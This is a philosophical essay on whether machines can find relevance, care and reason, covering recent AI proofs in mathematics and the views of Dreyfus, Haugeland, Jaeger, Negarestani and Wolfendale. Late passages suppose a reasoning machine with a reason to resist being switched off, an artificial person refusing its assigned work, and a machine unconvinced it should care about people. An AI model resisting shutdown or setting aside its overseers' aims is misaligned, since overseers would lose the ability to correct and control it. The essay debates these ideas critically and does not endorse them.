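Another of the October results shows that a famous problem can be solved without a new concept. The Riemann hypothesis implies that a certain formula for the number of primes below N is never wrong by much more than the square root of N, which is a million when N is a trillion. The weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis implies only that the error is never much more than N^c, for some fixed c less than 1.

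OpenAI's system proved the weaker statement. Mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that this one needed none and instead combined old ideas in ways nobody had noticed. Alexander Dunn, who helped develop some of the techniques in the proof, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

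In this case, recombining what it had read, which skeptics of machine creativity often say is all a machine can do, was enough to solve a problem that experts had thought required a new concept. The problem only required a connection that they had missed, so experts' opinion that some other problem calls for real originality is weaker evidence than it used to be.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he had proved the full Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude. He wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Kai Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that the proof runs to 17 million lines and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

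The hypothesis is now a theorem, but nobody can say whether the proof contains a new concept. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages. Reading it at a hundred pages a day would take almost seven years. If good concepts shorten arguments, there may be concepts that would make this proof far shorter but that no human or machine has found yet.

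### Deciding what is worth asking

Mathematicians had begun to argue about what such proofs are worth before most of these results appeared. On 11 September, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presented a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, including Terence Tao. They accept that AI can solve major problems, and even write of "AI-conceived ideas", but they object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. The proxy used to be reliable because anyone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found new methods, which other mathematicians would then simplify and teach. If nobody can read a proof, solving the problem is no longer a reliable sign of that understanding.

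Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but didn't sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) says that some mathematicians seek understanding to help them solve problems, while for others understanding is the goal, and that neither attitude is wrong. His research group in Cambridge had been trying to get computers to prove interesting theorems by studying how people do it. Language models can now prove such theorems without any of the group's insights. Engineers evidently didn't need a theory of human creativity to build a machine that finds proofs, so the machine's success tells us little about how people find them.

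In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies to the medallists that what counts as understanding has changed before. The proof that classifies all the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, fills thousands of pages. No one person can fully absorb it, but mathematicians use the result anyway. This fairly answers the complaint that a proof is worthless unless somebody understands all of it, but it doesn't help anyone decide which theorem to prove next.

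The critics' claim still stands on that point. Khot's conjecture mattered because he had identified one question whose answer would settle how hard a great many other problems are. OpenAI's model proved the conjecture, but a person had thought of the question. In *Mathematics and AI*, the computer scientist Leslie Ann Goldberg (2026) describes prompts that models have used to solve research problems in one go. The user tells the model to solve problem X, perhaps building on Y and Z, and not to give up. The user has therefore chosen X, and often has a good idea of what might help.

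Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that choosing questions requires understanding, because people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. If he is right, mathematicians can't leave all the understanding to machines and still choose the questions themselves. *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (Tao, 2026) quotes a report in which Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences expects human expertise to remain crucial for identifying promising questions and providing key ideas. The expectation about key ideas already looks doubtful after the Unique Games proof.

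The part about questions may be wrong too. M. Levent Doğan, who also replied to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts, asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but stay limited in other ways. Developers have concentrated on problems whose answers a program can check, since these are the easiest to reward. Training a model to ask good questions is much harder because mathematicians may need decades to find out whether a question was worth asking, but this is again a difficulty about the resources and guidance a search needs. One test would be to train a model only on mathematics from before 2002, ask it what people should work on, and see whether any of its questions is as fruitful as Khot's.

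## Does intelligence need a living body or something at stake?

Mathematicians may spend years deciding which question deserves their attention. People make smaller decisions of this kind all day, usually without noticing. A woman crossing a road attends to the van coming towards her without first considering the number of windows in the building opposite and setting it aside.

In 1984 Dennett told a story about three robots to show why this is hard for a machine. Each robot needs its spare battery, which is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The first robot works out that pulling the wagon out of the room will bring the battery with it. It knows the bomb is on the wagon too, but doesn't work out that the bomb will also come along. The designers build the second robot to deduce the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon won't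 change the colour of the walls. They program the third robot to ignore irrelevant consequences. It sits outside the room, marking thousands of consequences as irrelevant one by one, until the bomb goes off.

Philosophers call this the problem of relevance, or the frame problem (a name that first referred to a narrower problem in logic, how to state everything an action leaves unchanged). A robot that checks every fact will run out of time, but one that skips facts at random may miss the bomb. Even with 100 facts, there are about 10^30 ways to choose which to consider.

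### The Inuit speaker in Emerson Hall

Learning from experience raises the same difficulty. Putnam, in *Much Ado About Not Very Much* (1988), borrows an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. As far as Putnam knows, nobody who has entered Emerson Hall, a building at Harvard, has been able to speak Inuit. Many people have entered it, so there is plenty of evidence for the rule that anyone who enters can't speak Inuit. Ukuk lives in Alaska and speaks Inuit. According to the rule, he will lose that ability if he enters Emerson Hall.

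Nobody would predict that Ukuk will stop speaking Inuit when he enters a new place. Goodman's explanation is that the rule implying this conflicts with a better-supported one, that people don't lose a language by going somewhere new. Putnam doubts that people reach this answer by comparing the evidence. As a child, he didn't know how often either rule had been confirmed, but he would still have known that Ukuk would go on speaking Inuit. He suggests that people may be born inclined to believe such things.

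Even seeing that two things are alike can take background knowledge. Knives come in many shapes, but people make most of them to cut or stab. A system that groups them together therefore needs some knowledge of people's purposes.

Putnam saw two ways to give a machine all this knowledge. Researchers could write it down, which would take generations and probably couldn't be done. Or they could build a machine that picked it up from people, as a child does while learning a language. He thought only the second project deserved the name "artificial intelligence", but he knew of nobody with an interesting idea about how such a general learning method would work. He thought some relatively closed areas, such as theorem proving in pure mathematics, might be easier. He denied that he was trying to prove that AI would fail.

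### Dreyfus on bodies and needs

Hubert Dreyfus thought that people don't usually have to search for what is relevant, because their needs and bodies have already organised the situation they are in. A thirsty man in a strange kitchen goes to the tap without first listing everything in the room and rating how relevant each item is to his thirst.

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus takes his account of the body from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. Someone learning to drive or dance begins by following rules, slowly and awkwardly, and at some point the body takes over. Dreyfus denies that the rules have merely become unconscious, because a skilled person can cope with endless variations that the rules didn't mention. He considers perception a skill too. To feel that a cloth is silk, people must learn to move their hands in a certain way and have certain expectations.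 Until then, they have only confused sensations.

Dreyfus also describes how a skill could begin without any rules or geometry. Someone waves a hand at random, happens to touch something, and finds that this satisfies a need. To touch it again, the person only has to follow the principle "Do that again." The need determines which of the many random movements is worth repeating.

He concluded that artificial intelligence is possible only if an artificial agent can have a body. He saw no reason in principle why people couldn't build such an agent from parts sufficiently like our own, but he doubted that a digital computer could control it.

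### What learned systems changed

Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, had already attacked Dreyfus's use of these ideas in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He granted that Merleau-Ponty saw what was wrong with crude behaviourist models of people, but pointed out that computers don't have to follow those models, so the models' flaws don't limit robots.

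Later machines proved Dreyfus right that hand-written rules wouldn't be enough, though many AI researchers at the time had thought they would be. He had also written that a machine could at best form specific hypotheses and check them against the data, which was a fair description of programs that looked for a list of features somebody had written down. But AlexNet, which had no body either, learned to sort photographs from examples, without anybody telling it what distinguishes a cat from a fox. "Do that again" is close to a description of reinforcement learning, which digital computers carry out very well.

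Language models also have a way of finding what is relevant in a text. At each token, the network calculates a score, s, for every token so far, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," a network at the word "big" might give "trophy" a score of 4 and two other words a score of 1 each. If we ignore the remaining words, "trophy" gets a weight of 0.91 and the other two get about 0.05 each, so the next step of the calculation depends mostly on "trophy". The network checks every word, but each check is a little arithmetic instead of a deduction, and the computer does a great many at once. The network doesn't go through its background knowledge item by item, because that knowledge is in the parameters that produce the scores.

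Training a model to predict text is close to the second of Putnam's projects, and current models easily answer questions like the one about Ukuk. SimpleBench is a test of over 200 written questions about everyday situations, some of them trick questions. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7% on it. The test's makers used to say on its website that these people had beaten every model, including one that scored 81.9%, but they have now crossed this out.

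In 1988 Dreyfus and his brother Stuart accepted that neural networks avoid his objection to rules, but argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs and had a body like theirs. Language models seem to be a counterexample, though they learned from text written by people with bodies. A model can predict that a tired walker will want a bench because many tired walkers have written about wanting one. Dreyfus may therefore have been right that our sense of what is relevant comes from our bodies and needs, but wrong that a machine must have its own body to use it.

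### Easy questions that models get wrong

If programs couldn't tell what matters, we would expect them to fail at things people find easy, and sometimes they do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four variants, and when a group counted only if a model answered all four correctly on every attempt, the five averaged about 86%.

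Visual perception errors caused 73% of the wrong answers. Most of these errors involved misjudging a position, direction or path, or miscounting objects, according to the figures in Rojas (2026), *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

These results slightly weaken the relevance argument. The question about the mugs specifies what to look for, so a model that miscounts them has misperceived the picture rather than attended to the wrong thing. Kelly and colleagues also built each group from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the test concentrates on known weaknesses. A success rate of about 97% on such questions is hard to reconcile with the idea that programs without bodies can't cope with everyday matters. But it is little evidence of how they would do without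 being told what to look for.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. In one of its videos, somebody runs after a bus and then stops, and the viewer has to notice the detail that explains why. Twenty people got 93.1% of the 522 questions right, while the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%. The most common cause of failure across the models was missing a decisive visual cue (21%), followed by misidentifying an object, person or role (20%). Only 5% of failures came from faulty reasoning about facts that the model had got right.

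Dreyfus could fairly claim this as support, because the models reason well enough once they have the right facts but often fail to pick those facts out. But a model may not need a body to improve. When Guo and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 tools to re-examine an image or video, its score on a subset of the questions rose from 30.8% to 51.3%. Across four models with such tools, failures from missed cues fell from 154 to 110, though mistakes about depth hardly changed. The comparison also favours people somewhat, because the researchers kept only questions whose answers every reviewer accepted.

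The results also count against the claim that programs can't recognise relevance at all. Astra scored 6.6% without the pictures and 53.6% with them, and it could hardly have improved that much without some ability to tell which details mattered.

### Caring about getting it right

A system could be good at picking out facts without caring whether it got them right. John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn". He held that understanding requires caring about getting things right.

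Haugeland thought that people's thoughts are about real things because people are committed to not accepting results that can't be right. Suppose two bookkeepers each find that their accounts are £40 out. One checks the receipts until she finds the mistake, and the other changes a figure to make the columns agree. Both end up with matching columns, but only the first shows this commitment, since she was trying to find out what the firm had spent.

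Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, developed this view in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He says present computers do "reckoning", which means they process representations, often far better than people can. "Judgment" requires a thinker to answer to the world rather than to her representation of it. For example, a navigation system might direct a driver over a bridge that a flood has washed away. The directions match the map perfectly, but she stops because she is trying to cross the river, and the map is only a means of doing so.

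An engineer could add a camera that detects the missing bridge and corrects the map. On Smith's view this wouldn't be judgment, because the system would only be making one representation match another. The driver believes that the map and what she sees are about the same bridge, and she knows that both could be wrong. In thick fog she might distrust her own eyes and get out to look. Smith didn't rule out machines with judgment, but he thought that no existing approach, including deep learning, was leading to one. He worried that people would give tasks that need judgment to systems that can only reckon.

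But the driver has access to the bridge only through her senses, her instruments and what other people tell her. She can't compare a representation with the world as it is apart from any representation, so answering to the world has to show in how she handles the representations she has. She treats a disagreement between them as a sign that at least one is mistaken, and she may keep checking even when they agree, but a machine could do these things too.

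Smith would reply that the machine must also care about the result. Caring can't just mean having a feeling, since a bored proofreader who catches every error still holds the text to the right standard. If caring means being committed to a standard and acting accordingly, it is less clear that it requires emotions or a body.

### Organisms and their own problems

Some biologists think caring comes from the need to stay alive. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself or it will die, so things can go well or badly for it, whatever anybody else wants. These biologists conclude that organisms can define their own problems and that algorithms can't.

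Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) base their argument in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* on "affordances", the opportunities for action that a thing offers. A screwdriver is for turning screws, but people can also use one to open a tin of paint or prop up a window. Roli and colleagues argue that nobody could list all the uses of an object in advance, so no algorithm can deal with them. They conclude that only organisms can take advantage of new uses, so AI cannot reach general intelligence as long as it relies on algorithms.

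Nobody can list every use of a screwdriver in advance, but that doesn't establish that a machine can't find new ones. Nobody can list every sentence that people will write either, yet language models respond sensibly to new sentences every day. To find a new use for a screwdriver, a machine needs some way of connecting its properties, such as being stiff and narrow, with the job that needs doing. The machine doesn't have to find every possible use, and people don't find them all either.

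Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that the step from an undefined problem to a defined one can't be an algorithm. An algorithm, they say, works in a "small world", where every problem is already well defined. Organisms live in a "large world", where most problems are poorly defined and the clues are scarce and ambiguous. Rules of thumb can shorten a search, but to know which one applies, an organism must already have recognised what kind of situation it is in, and so what is relevant. It can't solve this by searching for the right place to search, because that search would need its own search space, and so on without end.

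Their account of how organisms manage this step starts with the cell. A cell's enzymes drive the chemical reactions that supply the material for new enzymes, so the cell keeps producing its own parts. Its most basic goal, which nobody gave it, is to keep doing this. Sugar and toxins matter to a bacterium because they help or hinder it in doing so. Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that algorithms don't make themselves in this way, so artificial "agents" aren't proper agents and won't become so.

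The regress ends as soon as something is fixed, which is also the weakness in Haugeland's argument about changing the rules of thought. In an example from Jaeger and colleagues themselves, a bacterium swims towards sugar by an automatic response that evolved through trial and error over many generations. Selection framed the problem, and the bacterium inherited the result. If this counts as solving the problem of relevance, it is hard to see why a network can't solve it with responses shaped by training.

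Jaeger and colleagues object that an outside programmer has to supply an algorithm's frame, even if only indirectly. But selection shaped the bacterium's response before the bacterium existed. In the LessWrong discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, one contributor disputes the claim that nothing a machine does comes from the history of its internal organisation. The contributor says language models have plenty of such history in the parameters that training produced.

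Jaeger and colleagues also allow that a program could mimic how organisms find what is relevant, and deny only that it could capture the process completely. Like Landgrebe and Smith's argument about modelling brains, this leaves open the possibility that a machine might do very well without a complete copy. A program that mimicked the process well enough could run a factory or plan a robbery, whether or not it had goals of its own.

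### Artificial life

The philosopher Jensen Suther also connects reason with life. Drawing on Hegel, he holds that artificial intelligence would require artificial life, so he doesn't rule out machines that reason. The idea is roughly that a living thing has a standard of its own because it can fail at living, whereas a thermostat can fail only at what its owner wants it to do. People are living things that can also ask whether they are living as they should.

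Suther criticises Dreyfus for leaving skilled action without standards. A driver who has cut corners for thirty years does it as smoothly and unthinkingly as a careful driver takes them properly. If skill is just the body's fluent response to a situation, neither driver is better than the other. Dreyfus did have a kind of standard, "maximum grasp", which depends on how well someone is coping. But he said that it varies with the person's goals, so it can't be used to decide whether saving four seconds is worth the danger to a cyclist. The driver can decide that only by weighing reasons, and Dreyfus's account of skill leaves little room for that.

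This is a good objection to Dreyfus, but it makes the appeal to life harder to defend. The careless driver is as alive as the careful one, and her habit may never harm her. She misjudges how much the cyclist's safety matters.

### Why must the stakes be biological?

Suppose engineers built a robot that had to find its own electricity and make its own spare parts, and that stopped for good if it failed. Suther could count this as artificial life. Jaeger and colleagues think only organisms have the organisation that matters, but they define it by how a thing's parts produce one another, not by what the parts are made of. They give no clear reason why a machine could never be organised this way.

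Survival is also a doubtful standard for reasoning. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that the most basic norm is that "the right thing to do is what keeps me alive". Hunger strikers risk death for a cause. Some of them may be mistaken, but the fact that they will die if they carry on doesn't show that they are. People also reason well about prime numbers, which don't affect whether most of us live or die. Jaeger and colleagues present survival only as a starting point from which organisms developed richer goals. That origin, like a history of selection, may explain how people came to have standards, but not what makes an answer in arithmetic correct.

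Commitments can give someone a way to fail that has nothing to do with staying alive. A translator who promises a text by Friday fails if she doesn't deliver it, though her health is unaffected. One could reply that promises matter to her only because she has a limited life that can go well or badly, and that a being nothing could harm would lose nothing by breaking one. But the person waiting for the text would still lose something. A surgeon's patient likewise has far more at stake in an operation than the surgeon does, and the surgeon has to answer to the patient's condition, not to her own. So even if reasoning well requires something to be at stake, the stakes needn't belong to the one who reasons. (Wolfendale, who also draws on Hegel, likewise rejects the view that reason needs a living body.)

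The answer affects what aims a reasoning machine would have. If Suther is right, engineers can't build one without also giving it a life to lose, and therefore a reason to resist being switched off. If it is enough for something to be at stake for other people, a machine could reason about what is good for a patient without having any interest in its own survival.

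## Could a machine reason even if reason cannot be reduced?

The philosophers Reza Negarestani and Peter Wolfendale reject reduction but think that machines could reason. They take reasoning to be giving reasons, answering challenges and revising one's views, and think anything that can do this can reason, whatever it is made of. But they deny that skill at prediction or problem-solving is enough for reason, or that a description of the machinery could explain what makes a reason good. Wolfendale calls this position neorationalism in his essay collection *The Revenge of Reason* (2025).

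### From clever behaviour to a mind

In *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018), Negarestani, a former systems engineer, asks what someone would have to add to a simple machine to get a mind. In *Reengineering Philosophy*, a conversation with his editor Robin Mackay, he accepts that algorithms can reproduce many kinds of intelligent behaviour, such as recognising a pattern or getting through a maze. He denies that a large enough collection of such algorithms would be a mind. A phone may have one app that identifies mushrooms and another that suggests recipes, but the second won't withdraw a recipe when the first corrects its identification. In a mind, judgements are connected, so giving one up affects the others.

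Like Hegel, Negarestani defines mind by what it does. This is a kind of functionalism, but the functions are normative, because a judgement can be right or wrong and whoever makes it may have to defend it. He also thinks that describing a mind takes several levels. Engineers, for example, mean different things by the hardness of a metal beam when they study the whole beam, its crystals or its nanometre-scale structure. Similarly, describing the signals in a network doesn't show whether the network's conclusion follows. Negarestani calls theories that ignore these levels "flat". According to *Spirit in the Crypt* (Le, 2019), he complains that under such theories even a rock could have a mind.

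### Raising Kanzi

Much of the book follows an imaginary automaton called Kanzi. At each stage, Negarestani asks what Kanzi can already do and what it still lacks. He takes this method from Kant, who started from the fact that people know about objects and worked back to the abilities a mind needs to do so.

Kanzi begins with sensors and a few built-in preferences, such as preserving itself, but no concepts. In a scene from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, it senses a fuzzy grey item (a monkey) come out from behind another fuzzy item (a bush), approach a black one (the monolith) and make a noise. To register this, Kanzi has to place the items in space and remember what it sensed a moment ago. Kant thought that seeing an object also requires recognising that all these impressions are of one thing. Negarestani, in *An Outside View of Ourselves as a Toy Model AGI*, compares this to building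 a Lego robot. A child can sort the blocks by colour and shape, but needs the idea of a robot to know which ones belong together, and Kanzi doesn't have ideas of this kind yet.

To acquire them, Kanzi needs a community rather than another part. In one of several chapters titled *This I, or We or It, the Thing, Which Speaks*, Negarestani writes that what Kanzi needs is "not a structure that belongs to the automaton itself". He gives Kanzi a device for making sounds and introduces it to Sue and Matata, two automata who can already talk. Suppose the monkey walks behind the monolith. For Kanzi it has gone, but Sue, standing on the other side, reports that it is still there. Kanzi can make sense of both its own view and Sue's report only by distinguishing how things look from how they are. The idea that thinking depends on a community whose members correct one another comes from Hegel. Hegel also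 held that a community can revise its most basic concepts, which Kant had treated as fixed.

So far Kanzi has only attached sounds to situations, much as an animal's alarm call goes with predators. The call doesn't indicate which predator is coming or where it is. Kanzi does better once it breaks its continuous noise into separate sounds and combines them, so that one indicates the kind of predator and another the place. But this still isn't enough, because a situation can cause a sound without anyone making a claim they could justify, a distinction Negarestani takes from Sellars.

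Negarestani uses Brandom's theory to explain what is missing. Kanzi means something by "red" only if it treats calling a thing "red" as committing it to calling the thing "coloured" and as ruling out calling it "green". If Sue objects that the thing is really red mixed with blue, and Kanzi accepts this, it must call the thing purple and give up any conclusions that depended only on its being red.

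Kanzi is now what the philosopher Jay Rosenberg called a CHILD, a "Concept-Having Intelligence of Low Degree". Negarestani sets out a curriculum for it, developing Turing's idea of building a child machine and teaching it. Eventually Kanzi toasts a marshmallow over a fire it has made. Moynihan (2019) explains in *The Child is the Parent of the Geist* that the automaton is named after a real bonobo, who signed for "stick" and "marshmallow" near a fire and then made himself a dessert.

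If Negarestani is right, engineers can't produce general intelligence just by improving a single machine. They would have to bring it up among speakers. But Sue and Matata are already generally intelligent, so the story starts with the kind of intelligence it is meant to build. Negarestani admits this "sleight of hand" in another chapter of *This I, or We or It, the Thing, Which Speaks* and replies that human guardians could take their place. This is a good answer for an engineer, since plenty of people could teach a machine. But it doesn't explain how there came to be any speakers to do the teaching, and Negarestani agrees that the substitution hides the question of how language arose. Triple Ampersand's *Stupidity & Geist* (2019), a sympathetic review, lists several questions the book leaves open, including how normative judgements emerge.

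### How much like us?

Kanzi is supposed to share our ability to reason but not everything else about us. Negarestani thinks two opposed groups overlook this possibility. One group holds that only something with our biology could have a mind, and the other holds that enough prediction or problem-solving will produce one. He says both groups start from too narrow a picture of what people are.

He also hopes that an artificial mind would escape some of our habits of thought, such as our sense that time runs in one direction. The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann suggested that the direction of time might be local, just as people on Earth call the direction towards its centre "down" although space itself has no up or down. A being that experienced time differently might notice assumptions in our physics that we find hard to see. But it could persuade us that they were mistaken only if it gave reasons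 and listened to ours.

Negarestani infers that we needn't fear a malevolent artificial intelligence. As Le reports, he argues that a machine with concepts and autonomy would have ideals open to correction by reasoning. But such a machine might consider every argument for caring about other people and find none of them convincing. Being open to correction makes a machine safe only if good reasoning would lead it to care about other people, and Kanzi's education doesn't establish that.

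### Revising any rule and any aim

Wolfendale begins by arguing that reason can revise any of the rules that govern how we think, rather than building on secure foundations. Its practical counterpart is autonomy, the ability to change any of our aims. His example is the mathematical physicist Jonathan Gorard, who had always been the cleverest person in the room until he got stuck on a problem that another student solved at once. Gorard realised that he wasn't "that guy", and felt free to work on the applied mathematics he found more interesting. He had given up the aim of becoming the best pure mathematician rather than finding a better way to achieve it.

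In the Aeon essay, Wolfendale divides what makes people distinctive into three capacities. Wisdom is the capacity to make good use of intelligence, creativity is the capacity to invent rules, and autonomy is the capacity to question one's motives. A traffic engineer whose council wants fewer jams needs only intelligence to set the lights to keep cars moving. She shows wisdom if she notices that the jams happen when schools open and reframes the problem by asking why so many parents drive. She shows creativity if she then comes up with a scheme nobody has tried, and autonomy if she asks whether she wants to spend her life helping cars go faster.

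Wolfendale thinks creativity will always be scarce because it is easier to recognise a good novel or check a proof than to produce one. Encryption depends on a gap of this kind, since anyone with the key can decrypt a message that would take a very long time to crack without it. He says no amount of computing power can close the gap. Most computer scientists think such a gap exists, but nobody has proved it.

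In Wolfendale's account of autonomy, people have many projects, preferences and principles, and revise them when they conflict. Nobody can choose all their aims from nothing, because someone with no aims would have no reason to choose one thing over another. But if a single fixed aim, such as survival or pleasure, settled all the others, then biology or upbringing would have made the choice. On this view, we construct the self as we decide who we want to be, rather than discovering one that was hidden.

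### Free thought before free action

According to John Haugeland and John Vervaeke, we can change how we think because we are agents with needs and commitments. Wolfendale reverses this explanation and treats our agency as depending on our ability to change how we think. To question an aim, a person has to see it as one possibility among others, find reasons against it and sometimes imagine a way of living she has never come across, all of which are kinds of thinking. A creature that couldn't do this might act very flexibly, but it would have no way to assess its aims.

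If Wolfendale is right, a machine could be wise and creative without being autonomous, and engineers could build one that thinks without giving it a life to lose. But thinking may itself require caring about something. The physicist had to care about something else to see being stuck as a chance to do it, and a mathematician has to want something from a definition before she can tell which of two is better. A machine might borrow those standards from its users, but then its thinking would depend on their aims. Wolfendale partly grants this when he says that unpredictable personal lives are a source of creative ideas.

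### Why make equals?

Wolfendale concludes that we should build "artificial souls we see as equals". By souls he means persons, not anything immaterial.

Wolfendale's argument is about what happens to people who leave their choices to machines that have no preferences of their own. Imagine that everyone watches films generated to suit their individual taste. No two people have seen the same film, so nobody can tell a friend that she has missed the point of the ending, and she never has to defend her taste to anyone else. Wolfendale worries that the same could happen in science and politics if we took our beliefs from anonymous systems instead of experts we can hold to account. A machine that was a person could argue with us and would have to answer for its mistakes.

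This is a good reason to want equals, but we already have billions of them in other people. People could keep the roles of critic, judge and scientist for themselves and use machines as tools. Wolfendale's conclusion depends on the further assumption that we will hand over these roles anyway. An artificial person would also be free to refuse them, so a company that built one to review films would have to accept that it might choose other work.

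### What has overtaken Wolfendale's claims

Some of what the Aeon essay says about current machines is out of date. It says that AI can't replace human enquiry at present because people have to define the possible solutions first, but nobody had done this for the code in the Unique Games proof. The essay also says that language models are less capable than most humans. That was doubtful even when the essay was published, and it is now wrong about mathematics and most written questions, though people are still much better at noticing the telling detail in a video.

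An older claim has also become outdated. In *Artificial Bodies and the Promise of Abstraction*, Wolfendale (2021) said there was no easy way to make a neural network handle a wider range of inputs and outputs without retraining it from scratch. Users now give models new tasks just by describing them.

The proof is stronger evidence against his examples than against his theory. The model invented something while pursuing a goal that somebody else had set, and his theory allows for this kind of creativity without autonomy. He even predicted in the essay that machines would soon be inventing rules of their own. His point about asking better questions also still holds, since people chose the conjecture.

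### Bodies and values

Wolfendale's critics say that he abstracts too much from the body. In the 2021 interview he replies that they conflate three things a body does for thought. It gives thinking a physical form, it lets the thinker act on its surroundings and sense the results, and it gives the thinker an immediate practical grip, as when someone reaches for a cup without planning the movement. People usually have all three, but he thinks they could be separated. A brain could in principle control a distant robot, and a player in a virtual world could have the practical grip without being physically there.

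He also points out that thought can go beyond the skills it started from. The mathematician Stephen Smale proved that a sphere can be turned inside out without creasing, provided it can pass through itself. No physical ball can do this, and at the time nobody could picture how. Several mathematicians worked out a way, including Bernard Morin, who was blind. They were all thinking about the same sphere even though they didn't share the same senses, and Wolfendale sees no reason why a machine couldn't think about it too.

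This works well for mathematics, but the critic Georgie Newson doubts that it works for values. In *Artificial reason*, Newson (2026) discusses Wolfendale's support for access to hormones and surgery that change people's sexual characteristics. She says the natural reason to support it is that it relieves distress and makes people more equal, not that we are free to do it. In her view, we have to rely on facts about our bodies, desires and societies to tell good uses of technology from bad ones. Wolfendale can accept much of this, because he also says that without such influences we would have no reasons to choose at all. But he then has to explain where an artificial person's first cares would come from. A child gets hers from hunger, affection and the people around her, while a machine would presumably get its own from training.

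### Speakers, parrots and slime moulds

Newson's objection about language is harder to answer. In her summary, Wolfendale holds that autonomy depends on norms, norms on reason, and reason on language, which lets us keep drawing out and correcting what our beliefs imply. On this view, language models should be more autonomous than dogs or newborn babies, because they produce language. Yet Wolfendale has compared language models to trained parrots. Newson asks how he can be so sure that animals lack what makes a creature rational if it is something other than speech, such as the way a mind is organised.

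His best reply is to judge speakers by what they do with sentences. Someone who can recite an objection but never changes her mind because of one isn't using language to revise anything. But under that test he can't rule out language models simply because they are language models, and would have to look at how they respond to objections. In his own essay, he attributes the improvement in models that write out intermediate steps to the fact that "language is the medium of metacognition", or thinking about one's own thinking, which makes the comparison with parrots harder to defend.

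Newson suggests that evolution has produced many kinds of reasoner with different degrees of autonomy. Some theorists count even a slime mould creeping towards glucose as a reasoner, because it seems in some minimal way to treat the glucose as good. Wolfendale's Aeon essay is less strict about animals than Newson's summary implies. It says that a crow bending a hook to reach grubs looks like actual reasoning, and it draws the dividing line at asking which goals to pursue. This clearly separates people from slime moulds, but it gives Wolfendale little reason to think that nothing lies between them.

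### Is freedom a hidden final goal?

Wolfendale says that any aim can be revised, but also that everyone should care about their own freedom and other people's, whatever else they want. Newson objects that this makes freedom a final goal, which we are not allowed to give up, and that "freedom" has become another name for what older theories called the good.

Something has to stay fixed in a thinker who revises everything else, such as Hamilton's rule of dropping one requirement when nothing satisfies them all, but the fixed part needn't be a goal. A person who wants to play fair chess has to follow the rules, but she isn't trying to follow them as many times as possible. Wolfendale could say that freedom is likewise a condition of having aims of one's own. But he also wants us to promote it, which makes it look much more like a goal.

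The step from one's own freedom to other people's also needs an argument. Wolfendale says that our ability to understand and change ourselves depends partly on doing so together. Newson replies that someone could treat this dependence as one more natural obstacle to overcome. An artificial person might also treat it that way once it no longer needed people to talk to.

### From a philosophical programme to a working machine

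Neither philosopher offers a design an engineer could follow. *Reza Negarestani's Intelligence & Spirit*, a reader's guide to Negarestani's book, notes that the book has little on deep learning and nothing on aligning machines with human values.

The book's most technical proposal is about language. In Turing's model, a machine receives an input, works on it alone and halts. In a conversation, each move depends on the other speaker's last one, and Negarestani thinks that meaning comes from exchanges like this. He draws on ludics, a logic developed by Jean-Yves Girard that treats proof as a kind of game between two sides. Triple Ampersand considers this the most original part of the book. The proposal describes conversation better than Turing's model does, but it doesn't go beyond computation, because a single computer can simulate two others exchanging messages.

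Kanzi senses things first, then learns to speak in the company of others. Developers have built fluent machines in almost the opposite order, starting language models with text and adding correction and pictures later. Negarestani could say that the text came from a community and that the models still haven't joined it. But a machine evidently doesn't need to develop as Kanzi does to write a correct proof or find a mistake in one, and this counts against his account as a guide to engineering.

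Le doubts that judgement needs a community. He defends Nick Land, who welcomes the prospect of machine intelligence that leaves human reason behind, and uses Land's example of bitcoin. The network distinguishes real payments from fraudulent copies automatically, without anybody giving reasons. But it can only apply the test its programmers wrote. If a thief steals someone's password and spends her coins, the network accepts the payment, and people have to decide whether it should have.

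### Is this reduction after all?

Wolfendale describes himself as a "computationalist at heart" and says that norms aren't metaphysically mysterious. He rejects only the crude version of computationalism, in which the brain is hardware and the mind is software, so a reductionist might see little left to disagree with.

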